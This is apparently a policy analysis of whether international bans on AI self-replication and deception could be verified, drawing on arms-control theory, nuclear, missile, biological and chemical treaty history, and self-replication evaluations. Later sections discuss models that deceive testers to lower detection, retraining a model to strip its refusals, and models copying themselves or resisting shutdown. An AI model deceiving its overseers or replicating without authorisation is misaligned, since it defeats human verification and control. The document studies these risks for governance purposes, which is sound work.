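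History still gives some support to acting early. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have banned several weapons in advance, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed, and that a ban can be easier before armed forces rely on the weapon. They add that states which legislate early often guess wrong about how a technology will develop, as with the gas canisters at Ypres. The two lessons conflict for AI, because companies and governments are coming to rely on these capabilities while researchers are still working out how to measure them. Shaw and colleagues have planned a second conference for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as a partner.

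## What arms-control theory says makes a ban verifiable

Most of the critics' objections concern whether an inspector could recognise a forbidden AI system. Political scientists who study arms control have examined why even a state that is complying may have good reason to keep inspectors out. Access that is good enough to prove compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit. This transparency-security trade-off affects agreements on tanks and missiles as well as software.

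### Enough access to deter, but not enough to endanger

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections needed to catch cheating would also reveal how to attack them. Arms are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to build fewer. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government could remove this fear by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time, since any cheating would then be discovered at once. Governments refuse because an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

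Their model has two states, a builder that may arm in secret and a monitor that may respond by attacking, arming in turn, or offering concessions in return for restraint. If the builder opens up to monitoring, the monitor is more likely to notice illicit arming, but may also gain an advantage in a war or an arms race. A deal needs a level of access that meets two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the builder prefers to comply (transparency), but must not reveal so much that the monitor would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (security).

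A simplified version needs five symbols. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring detects cheating, *L* what a state loses if caught, *G* what it gains by cheating, *C* the security cost of the access, and *S* what the state saves through restraint. A deal is possible if some level of access satisfies both conditions:

*p* × *L* > *G*  and  *C* < *S*

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 20, *L* is 50 and *S* is 10. The chance of detection must then be more than 40%. The other numbers below are also invented.

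| Level of access | *p* | *p* × *L* | *C* with few secrets nearby | *C* with many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared sites | 0.5 | 25 | 4 | 12 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 0.9 | 45 | 15 | 40 |

With few secrets nearby, visits to declared sites satisfy both conditions, since 25 exceeds 20 and 4 is below 10. With many secrets nearby, no method satisfies both, because satellites and spies are too weak to deter cheating and any visit costs more than the deal saves. If the temptation to cheat, *G*, rises to 30, visits to declared sites no longer deter it, and no deal is possible even with few secrets nearby.

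The full model works out these gains and losses from what each state would get without a deal. If access revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat, because a builder whose cheating is seen at once gains nothing it could not have had by arming openly without a treaty. So in this model, secret cheating is a problem only because the access needed to detect it also reveals other information, which makes it dangerous to grant.

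Coe and Vaynman's most vivid example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. It especially obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The inspectors worked for the United Nations, which is a problem for campaigners who hope that an international technical body could audit AI developers. In principle, a third party could remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing other secrets by reporting only whether a state complies, but both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else confidential.

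Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in open shipyards, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down.

The cases make the mechanism believable, but they do not show how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings and inferred motives largely from what officials said and wrote. Those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they matter a great deal, but they may not be typical.

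### Telling forbidden from permitted

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) rates technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it is usually higher when each extra unit is cheap.

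When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look more closely. Closer inspection exposes more unrelated secrets if the technology is also widely integrated into other systems. Under this theory, technologies with both problems, including AI, fall into a "dead zone." Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but not widely integrated. States could therefore accept intrusive inspections of reactors and enrichment plants, because the visits reveal little about their other forces.

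The table places four objects on the two scales. Vaynman and Volpe do not rate an AI capability, so its placement is inferred from their criteria.

| Object | Distinguishability | Integration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | High | Low | It looks unlike a civilian launch site, and long-range rockets do few jobs |
| Biotechnology plant | Low | Low in armed forces, high in the civilian economy | The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons |
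| AI computing cluster | Low, although the building is easy to see | High | The same chips serve research, commerce and the military |
| AI capability, such as self-replication | Very low | High | The forbidden ability is made up of ordinary skills and has no physical form |

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet military and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 US intelligence could tell them apart because space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into silos. Vaynman and Volpe credit this growing difference for much of the success of the 1970s agreements, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. The monitor can use better satellites to see more, or the builder can separate its military and civilian facilities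 so that they are easier to tell apart.

Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 technologies over 29 periods. They judge that 23 of the periods strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. Five periods fall in the dead zone, among them cyber weapons and recent drones. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the fit with the theory themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the near-perfect record. Their data do not include AI, so their prediction that controls on it face "insurmountable challenges" is an extrapolation.

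Computing clusters are the hardest of the four to place. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as indistinguishable and highly integrated. That rating comes from a quick appendix coding of technologies they left out of the main study because they are not weapons. Daley puts clusters somewhere between silos and biotechnology, because they consume power, need cooling and depend on a concentrated supply chain. Both views are reasonable, since they answer slightly different questions. A satellite image can reveal a data centre but not whether it is training a chatbot or a military system. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would avoid some of this difficulty, because compliance would not depend on what the system was for.

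AI capabilities score poorly on every part of the distinguishability scale. A model that can copy itself has no physical signature, comes out of the same kind of training as one that cannot, and may need only one instruction to switch from permitted to forbidden use. Integration is high because self-replication draws on skills that customers pay for in AI systems, such as writing scripts, renting servers and moving files.

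### Proving that something is absent

It is harder for a state to prove that it has no nuclear weapons than to prove that it has one, because a single detonation proves possession, while proving absence means accounting for every place where a weapon might be. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the same imbalance for AI in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). A developer can demonstrate an ability quickly, but may need a great deal of evidence to convince a rival that it lacks the ability.

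Inspectors usually begin with what a state has declared, because a declaration is a concrete claim that they can check, and then look for omissions and inconsistencies. They can also account for a scarce input. If a country owns 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors can explain what 95,000 of them are doing, a secret project has at most 5,000 to work with, unless the country is also making chips in secret. (The numbers are illustrative.)

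Weapons inspectors can sometimes prove that a country has no weapons programme, because a programme has to be somewhere in the country and a country has a finite number of buildings. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors with permanent access could have shown that Iraq had abandoned its weapons, which others have thought impossible. The Iraq Survey Group did show it after the invasion.

Verifying a ban on an AI capability requires showing that no undeclared model exists and that declared models cannot do the forbidden thing. The first task resembles the search for hidden weapons, but the second has no close parallel in arms control. A chemist can learn what a shell contains by sampling it, whereas testers who have the complete model still have to work out what it can do.

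Suppose testers ask a model 300 times to copy itself, and it fails every time. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the testers could be about 95% confident that its chance of success is below 1% per attempt. But a model with a 1% chance would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The estimate also covers only the kinds of attempt the testers made, and someone may later find a better prompt or connect a new tool. Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so their search can never be complete in the way that a search of a site's buildings can.

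### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Verification always leaves some doubt, so somebody must decide how much is tolerable. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, finds that monitoring technology does not settle this. Evidence about instruments' detection limits, their false-alarm rates and the cost of evasion rules out some answers, and politicians choose among the rest. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow disagreed over the number of inspections for a full nuclear test ban. People who oppose a treaty for other reasons can also exploit the doubt by treating every imaginable method of cheating as proof that the treaty is unverifiable.

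Treaty supporters have had to defend imperfect verification openly. US Secretary of State George Shultz told legislators in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". In his defence of the 1987 missile treaty, quoted by Harack and colleagues, he argued that its measures were good enough.

Coe and Vaynman think accounts like Gallagher's put too much weight on domestic politics. They argue that hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off usually stops the other side from granting the access that would satisfy them. But their own account of Shultz's treaty, which eliminated the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles, fits Gallagher's view at least as well as theirs.

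In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at home. In the second round, it proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the details of permitted ones. Washington knew that Moscow could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with concealing waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. The new inspection design helped, but leaders on both sides had also changed their minds about which risks they could accept. No instrument measures *L* or *C* directly, so people have to judge them.

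### How the problems feed one another

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that in AI these difficulties form a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides. Its rival then becomes less sure of compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

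Daley thinks AI also speeds up the loop. Software that can find a secret training run can also let inspectors learn more than they should from routine compliance records. A series of chip reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. The monitored state must also consider what better software could extract from the same records years later. Stronger monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

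This argument is plausible, but nobody has yet run an AI verification regime where the loop could be observed. The opposite happened in the missile talks of the 1980s, when both sides accepted less access and more doubt and still signed. They had a strong reason to want a deal, and Daley assumes something similar. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor any training run above a set amount of computation. He concedes that a leading country that expected its advantage to become permanent would have little reason to join.

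Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors should be able to learn whether a state complies without learning anything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government, and the approach depends on early-stage technical tools.

Daley also wants a trusted panel to test claims about evasion in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. Opponents would find it harder to produce a new technical scare whenever agreement was close. Joint trials should begin before governments fix their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods for monitoring nuclear tests, is a precedent, but AI would need much shorter cycles. A regime would also need a quick way to challenge suspicious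 activity and penalties that rise in steps. Daley expects all this to slow the loop without stopping it.

### From computing power to capabilities

Daley's problem is much easier than the one the campaigners have set, because he wants to monitor a warning indicator and not capability itself. A large training run uses chips and electricity throughout, so evidence can appear before the model exists. Capability tests need a model to test, and although testers could use versions saved during training, a skill may appear late or after release. Daley warns that a regime which detects a violation after somebody has copied the model provides information rather than a warning. Verifiers of a ban on developing a capability would often detect violations that late.

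Verifying a capability ban also requires more sensitive access than verifying a limit on computing power. Chip logs may reveal a laboratory's schedule, but a serious capability test requires someone to operate the model itself, probably with its safeguards removed. The final report could be limited to pass or fail, but testers who adapt their methods to a model would still learn a lot about what else it can do. Doubts about compliance are also harder to bound. A dispute over computing power concerns the size of the hidden run that monitors might miss, whereas a critic of a capability ban can always propose a test that nobody has tried.

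One advantage of a capability line is that it addresses the actual danger. A computing threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to get more from the same chips, and Daley notes that reasoning models, which use more computation while answering, can gain abilities without a new training run.

### Self-replication and deception

The theory's forecast depends on how the self-replication red line is read. A ban on the ability to self-replicate falls in the dead zone, so Vaynman and Volpe's framework suggests that states would reach no agreement, or an unverified one like the Biological Weapons Convention. States would also have a strong incentive to cheat. Even a government with no interest in self-copying AI wants AI that can write software and manage servers. If removing the ability to self-replicate damaged those skills, the gain from cheating would be the value of the whole model.

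A ban on unauthorised copying looks much easier to verify, because the owners of machines where copies turn up have strong reason to report them and few governments would be tempted to cheat. In the simplified model, if *G* fell from 20 to 2 while *L* stayed at 50, a detection chance just above 4% would be enough. Coe and Vaynman set aside the case in which a state has no wish to arm, because it needs no deal. Uncontrolled copying may be close to that case, and the practical problem would then be carelessness more than cheating.

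Governments could also ban something broader that is easier to see. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers might have limited mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell civilian trucks from military ones, but the economy would have lost the use of motor vehicles. A ban on all AI models above a modest size would involve a similar trade-off.

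Deception breaks an assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model, which treats the chance of detection as a feature of the monitoring. A missile does not lower that chance, but an AI model that can mislead its testers might. Suppose, again for illustration, that tests catch a clumsy deceiver 60% of the time and a skilled one 10% of the time. With *L* at 50, the expected penalty drops from 30 to 5 as the violation becomes more serious. The wording of a red line also affects whether it can be verified. Harack and colleagues treat claims about intent as unverifiable even in theory, so on their view no test could verify a line against models that intend to deceive. A line against false statements to testers would give them something to observe, though they would still have to separate lies from mistakes.

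The comparison between AI and weapons is weakest in what the monitored state knows. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state chooses to arm and, if it succeeds, reveals the new weapon to gain bargaining power. Cheating can therefore be exposed either by the state itself or by monitoring. If success has probability *λ* in a given period and monitoring detects an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*, the total chance of exposure is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). A state would not advertise a model that deceives its own designers, and it might not know that it had one. Exposure would then depend on monitoring alone, and a penalty cannot deter a state from a breach it did not choose to commit.

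That ignorance also gives rivals a common interest that the model leaves out. A government whose own AI systems might be misleading it wants better tests for its own protection, whether or not a treaty requires them. Rivals could share testing methods without opening their laboratories to each other, as long as the methods did not reveal too much about the AI models they were developed on. Sharing methods would not show either government whether the other was complying, but it would help each check its own compliance.

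## How past treaties defined and detected a breach

In 1963, doubts about detection helped to stop the Cold War rivals from banning underground nuclear explosions. Negotiators disagreed about what would count as a breach and how to detect one. Seismologists from both sides then spent twenty years working together on ways to detect the explosions. Later treaties on missiles, biological weapons and chemical weapons took different approaches to defining and detecting breaches.

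### Nuclear tests

In the 1950s, alarm over radioactive fallout pushed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain towards a ban on all nuclear tests. Western and Soviet scientists who met in Geneva in July 1958 agreed fairly easily that monitors could detect tests in the air and the ocean. But an explosion deep underground may produce only tremors, which can be hard to tell apart from those of an earthquake.

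*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the only method the scientists accepted for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some stations. Western experts objected that a host country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires at its own stations. The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 land-based posts and expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which Soviet experts expected to number 20 a year and US experts 100.

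The scientists had data from just one contained underground explosion. After further tests in Nevada, American officials decided that the task was much harder. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken its tremors by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel thought a factor of ten more likely.

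In February 1960 the United States proposed a numerical line. The treaty would ban underground tests that caused tremors above magnitude 4.75, and inspectors would visit about 30% of the unidentified events. Washington expected that to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Magnitude was a proxy for the power of the bomb, and US experts took 4.75 to mean about 20 kilotons. Seismologists later measured how magnitude (*m*) relates to explosive yield in kilotons (*Y*), with logarithms to base 10:

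- Nevada test site: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Main Soviet test site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

At magnitude 4.75, the first formula gives about 10 kilotons and the second about 2.5. The same magnitude limit would have been roughly four times stricter for Moscow than for Washington, and in 1960 there were only hints of the difference. Using a test score as a red line for AI could lead to a similar error, because the same score may reflect different abilities in two models that were built differently.

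Moscow saw inspections as a cover for spying. It proposed three a year in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, believing that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had said Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Dean pointed out that the conversations had taken place without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

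By April 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections and the West wanted seven. In a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called the difference real but not impossible to resolve. Khrushchev wanted to settle the number and leave the rest for later, while the Western leaders wanted to know first how inspections would work. Kennedy's earlier letter shows why the procedure mattered. Inspectors needed to be sure they had reached the right place, and Moscow needed to be sure they saw nothing else on the way, since a suspicious tremor might come from beside a secret base.

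Daley calls both numbers, seven and three inspections a year, political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The governments were negotiating over the chance of catching a violation. The American proposal of 1960 implied about 67 unidentified events a year. Seven inspections would have covered roughly one in ten of these, and three would have covered fewer than one in twenty.

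Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections when the final talks opened in July 1963. The negotiators then left out underground tests, which removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that leaves radioactive debris outside the territory of the state responsible, according to the text at the National Archives. The treaty has no international verification, and the parties rely on their own monitoring, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

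The negotiators had set limits that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. But the treaty placed few limits on the weapons themselves. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, and Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not appear to constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

Even this line contained an undefined term, "radioactive debris." Negotiators did not discuss how to interpret it before they signed, according to the National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified US documents. Moscow took it to mean particles, while Washington also included gases. In January 1965, US monitors in the Far East collected material from an underground Soviet test, but the Soviet ambassador denied that any debris had crossed the border. In December 1970, an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive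 cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected particles from it.

Neither government wanted to end the treaty over such leaks. Washington protested privately about some of them, and in 1971 a US official described a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise them. The State Department publicly accused Moscow after a test in February 1987. It refused to give details of the fallout because they would reveal how it had gathered the intelligence, according to a press report from the time, *Soviet N-test attacked*. Monitors often detected the leaks, but this did not force either government to act.

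By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that they could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion was about zero a year. The earlier estimate of 100 to 500 had made a full ban look unverifiable. Richards and Zavales say that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. Higher spending was one reason. US national funding for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year before 1960. In March 1959 a government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on improvements, and the government went on to spend at that level.

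Better instruments did not produce a treaty by themselves, and two Swedish researchers concluded in 1973 that occasional expert meetings would not either. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recounts how their idea of a standing group led the disarmament conference in Geneva to create the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. He was a member. The group met until August 1996 and ran three worldwide trials:

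- In 1984 stations exchanged short summaries of the signals they had recorded.
- In 1991 they added full recordings, which experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, could analyse.
- From 1995 a prototype international data centre processed the signals continuously, with more than 50 countries taking part.

The experts practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so governments could take part without exposing their weapons programmes. They then passed their software and experience to the organisation in Vienna that does the monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

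This history is a reason not to be certain that AI capabilities can never be checked. But the earthquakes that seismologists had to distinguish from explosions did not change over those twenty years, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

### Missiles that shared a first stage

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to destroy the ones it owned, and keeping or building one after that was a breach. The definition was clear, but two Soviet missiles were hard to tell apart. The banned SS-20 and the permitted, longer-range SS-25 had identical first stages, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

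The article summarises *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), a paper by two researchers at a US national laboratory. The paper goes further and calls the missiles externally identical, which is too strong because the SS-25 had an extra stage. Still, a missile in its launch canister was hard to identify by eye.

An SS-20 carried three warheads, however, and an SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through a missile's casing, so inspectors could tell the types apart with a neutron detector, which caused little disruption to the missile unit. They did not have to open the missile or study the design of its warhead, so they learned little beyond the missile's type. The neutron measurement was still a proxy, because the treaty banned missiles by their range. It worked because redesigning a missile to give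 a false reading would have been slow and expensive.

AI presents a problem similar to that of the shared first stage. A developer can briefly retrain a permitted model to remove its refusals, producing a second model that is almost the same. An inspector could easily tell that the files differ by comparing them, but not what the second model can do that the first cannot. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no physical measurement equivalent to the neutron detector used for missiles. Researchers are trying to read a model's workings from its internal computations, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

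Even a numerical definition did not prevent a dispute. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a missile beyond the range limit, which Russia denied.

### Two bans defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Whether a vial of anthrax is legal depends on its intended use, so a vaccine laboratory may keep one that would be illegal in a weapons programme.

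Purpose is difficult to observe from outside. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme that violated it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

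From 1995 to 2001 member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. Drug companies feared that visits would expose their processes. Governments researching biodefence work with the same germs an attacker would use, and they did not want outsiders to learn which threats they were preparing for. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen biotechnology export controls, and Western governments refused. Help Net Security adds that research capability had spread widely and that too many parties had a stake in the outcome.

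The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines its ban by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. A factory can therefore make chlorine for water treatment, but an army that puts it into shells breaks the treaty.

Negotiators made this ban checkable by attaching three lists of chemicals to the general rule. The first covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for purposes such as research. The third covers bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was a poison gas in the First World War. The second covers chemicals that fall between these two groups. Governments declare activities involving listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation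 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit plants to compare the declarations with records and equipment. An undeclared reactor or a tonne of missing material is evidence in itself, so inspectors do not have to establish intent.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 belonged to a family that was not on any list. Using it as a weapon was still a breach, and member states added agents of that family to the first list the following year.

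The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped determined cheats. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no state did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared finding nothing or facing a demand in return.

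A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs thousands of tonnes, whereas a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large one. Chemical weapons were therefore easier to track in this respect, which helps explain why the lists worked for the Chemical Weapons Convention and have no equivalent in the Biological Weapons Convention.

### The precedents the campaigners cite

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites past treaties as proof that agreement is possible, and claims that humanity has "consistently" established binding rules when inaction would be catastrophic. The test-ban talks of 1963 and the biological protocol talks of 2001 are counterexamples, since in both cases governments gave up the part that needed inspection. The treaties that did result vary widely in what they require of states and who checks compliance.

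| Precedent | Binding on its parties? | Who checks compliance, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Yes | International inspectors account for nuclear material in states without the bomb. No equivalent system checks the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Yes | No inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | Yes | States report their own production and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the atmosphere |
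| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Yes | OPCW inspectors check declared stocks and industrial plants |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Yes | States report on themselves, and members can request a fact-finding mission |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | No | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Yes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined | International inspectors check members' nuclear material |

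The organisers also cite the High Seas Treaty, but it mainly sets rules for conservation and sharing benefits and has little bearing on how to verify a prohibition.

The cloning declaration is the weakest item on the list. The General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, so a government that thinks cloning embryos for research is compatible with human dignity can claim to agree with the declaration. An AI declaration with similar wording would be easy to adopt by the end of the year but would do very little to settle what is prohibited.

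The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent than the organisers suggest. It has no international inspectorate, but the banned gases end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that atmospheric levels of one of these gases, CFC-11, were falling too slowly to match the production that governments had declared. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Like the 1963 treaty, the protocol bans something that leaves evidence outside the country responsible.

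These agreements show that a prohibition can matter without inspectors. Several governments have been accused of making biological weapons, but none openly claims a right to do so. Mines have become much less acceptable even to armies whose governments never signed the ban. This supports the view of arms-control specialists such as Péczeli that norms can be useful where formal verification is impossible. It would be a mistake to reject a red line on AI only because nobody could inspect for violations.

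But the Call's signatories ask for "clear and verifiable" lines, and the organisers want any treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. Of the precedents in the table, only the chemical convention clearly has all three, though the non-proliferation treaty comes close for states without nuclear weapons. The other precedents are good evidence that governments can agree on prohibitions, but much weaker evidence that they can agree to verification. The treaties on mines and on prohibiting nuclear weapons also went ahead without the largest military powers. This makes them less useful as precedents for AI, because the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China.

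### Where AI fits

A ban on systems that can copy themselves most resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, as Vaynman and Volpe's two scales would suggest. Such a system, like a pathogen, can also multiply from one small sample. All three disputes that damaged the protocol talks have counterparts in AI. Companies would object to exposing their models, and rivals already quarrel over export controls on chips. Safety researchers are in a similar position to biodefence laboratories, because testing whether a model can copy itself means encouraging it to try, and an inspector might find it hard to tell that work from a project to build a self-copying system.

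A ban on actual unauthorised copying is more like the 1963 treaty, because a copy running on a stranger's machine in another country is comparable to debris that crosses a border. The leaks from underground tests suggest that governments would dispute the definition of a breach, for instance whether a program counts as a copy if it rents a server abroad but sends every question back to the original model. They also suggest that many breaches would be accidents. A government that expected to have accidents of its own might keep quiet about a rival's, so a treaty would need to state the consequences of an unintended breach, which the 1963 treaty did not do.

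Campaigners still have a good case for the chemical model. It shows that states can define a broad ban by purpose and still give inspectors something concrete to check. This partly answers the complaint that a precise AI red line soon stops matching the danger, because a precise list can be revised and the general ban covers whatever the list misses. The chemical industry also had trade secrets, yet it accepted inspections under agreed limits, and advanced AI has far fewer producers to inspect.

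An AI treaty on this pattern might ban uncontrolled self-replication in general terms and attach two lists. The first would contain models deliberately trained to copy themselves or resist shutdown. These models have few uses outside safety research, so each state could declare a small number and keep them under guard. The second would contain general-purpose models above a certain size, or systems with permission to rent computers and spend money. Their developers would declare them and accept checks. The organisers of the Call already see a role for the OPCW's work, and point to its March 2026 report, which begins a list of ways people might misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons.

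The comparison with chemicals fails in two ways. Sarin is the same molecule in every laboratory, whereas a model's abilities change with the instructions and tools it receives. The convention can also allow grams for research and forbid tonnes because grams cannot supply an army, but anyone with one copy of a dangerous model can make a million more. An AI list would therefore work best if it covered how a developer trained a model, how large it is and what it has access to. It would work less well for what the model can do, which is what the Call's example on self-replication prohibits.

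None of these treaties offers a good precedent for a ban on deception. The closest parallel is a problem that worried Western experts in 1958, that the operator of a seismic station might switch its wires. They refused to rely on stations run by the suspected country. Testers checking whether a model deceives them don't have that option, because the model's own answers and actions are a large part of the evidence.

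## What tests of self-replication can and cannot show

Self-replication should be easier to test than deception, because a tester can check whether a second copy of a model is running. Several research groups have run such tests since 2024. In one, a model copied itself in nine out of ten attempts. In another, a much newer model made 85 attempts and never produced a working copy. Both the models and the tasks differed, and researchers have used "self-replication" to mean several different things.

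### What counts as a copy

Under the least demanding definition, a model self-replicates if it copies its own files. These are its weights and its scaffolding, the program that feeds it instructions and carries out its commands. Any software with the right permissions can copy them, as backup programs do. The copy does not run until something starts it on a machine with suitable chips.

Most researchers therefore require a working copy. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, say an AI system must create a running, separate copy with the same functions, on a device "which it has access to". The testers tell the system to start but don't help it, and it doesn't have to find or pay for the second machine.

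The most demanding definitions of self-replication involve surviving and spreading without help. According to Pan and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described systems that sustain themselves, make copies and maintain a network of them. OpenAI once listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines self-replication as models making new copies of themselves without anyone explicitly prompting them. This definition partly concerns what a model is inclined to do, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) calls propensity and treats separately from capability. The institute's own tests measure capability, since they score models on tasks that testers set.

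Other researchers have used "replication" even more loosely. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an AI agent that manages an online service learns that something is shutting the service down. Replication there means starting a duplicate of the service, as ordinary cloud software does whenever demand rises. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a program that copies itself, so a model could pass without copying itself. An attempt succeeded only if the program's copy could produce a working copy in turn. Five frontier models and two mid-sized downloadable ones managed it in November, while none of the small models on the researchers' own machines did.

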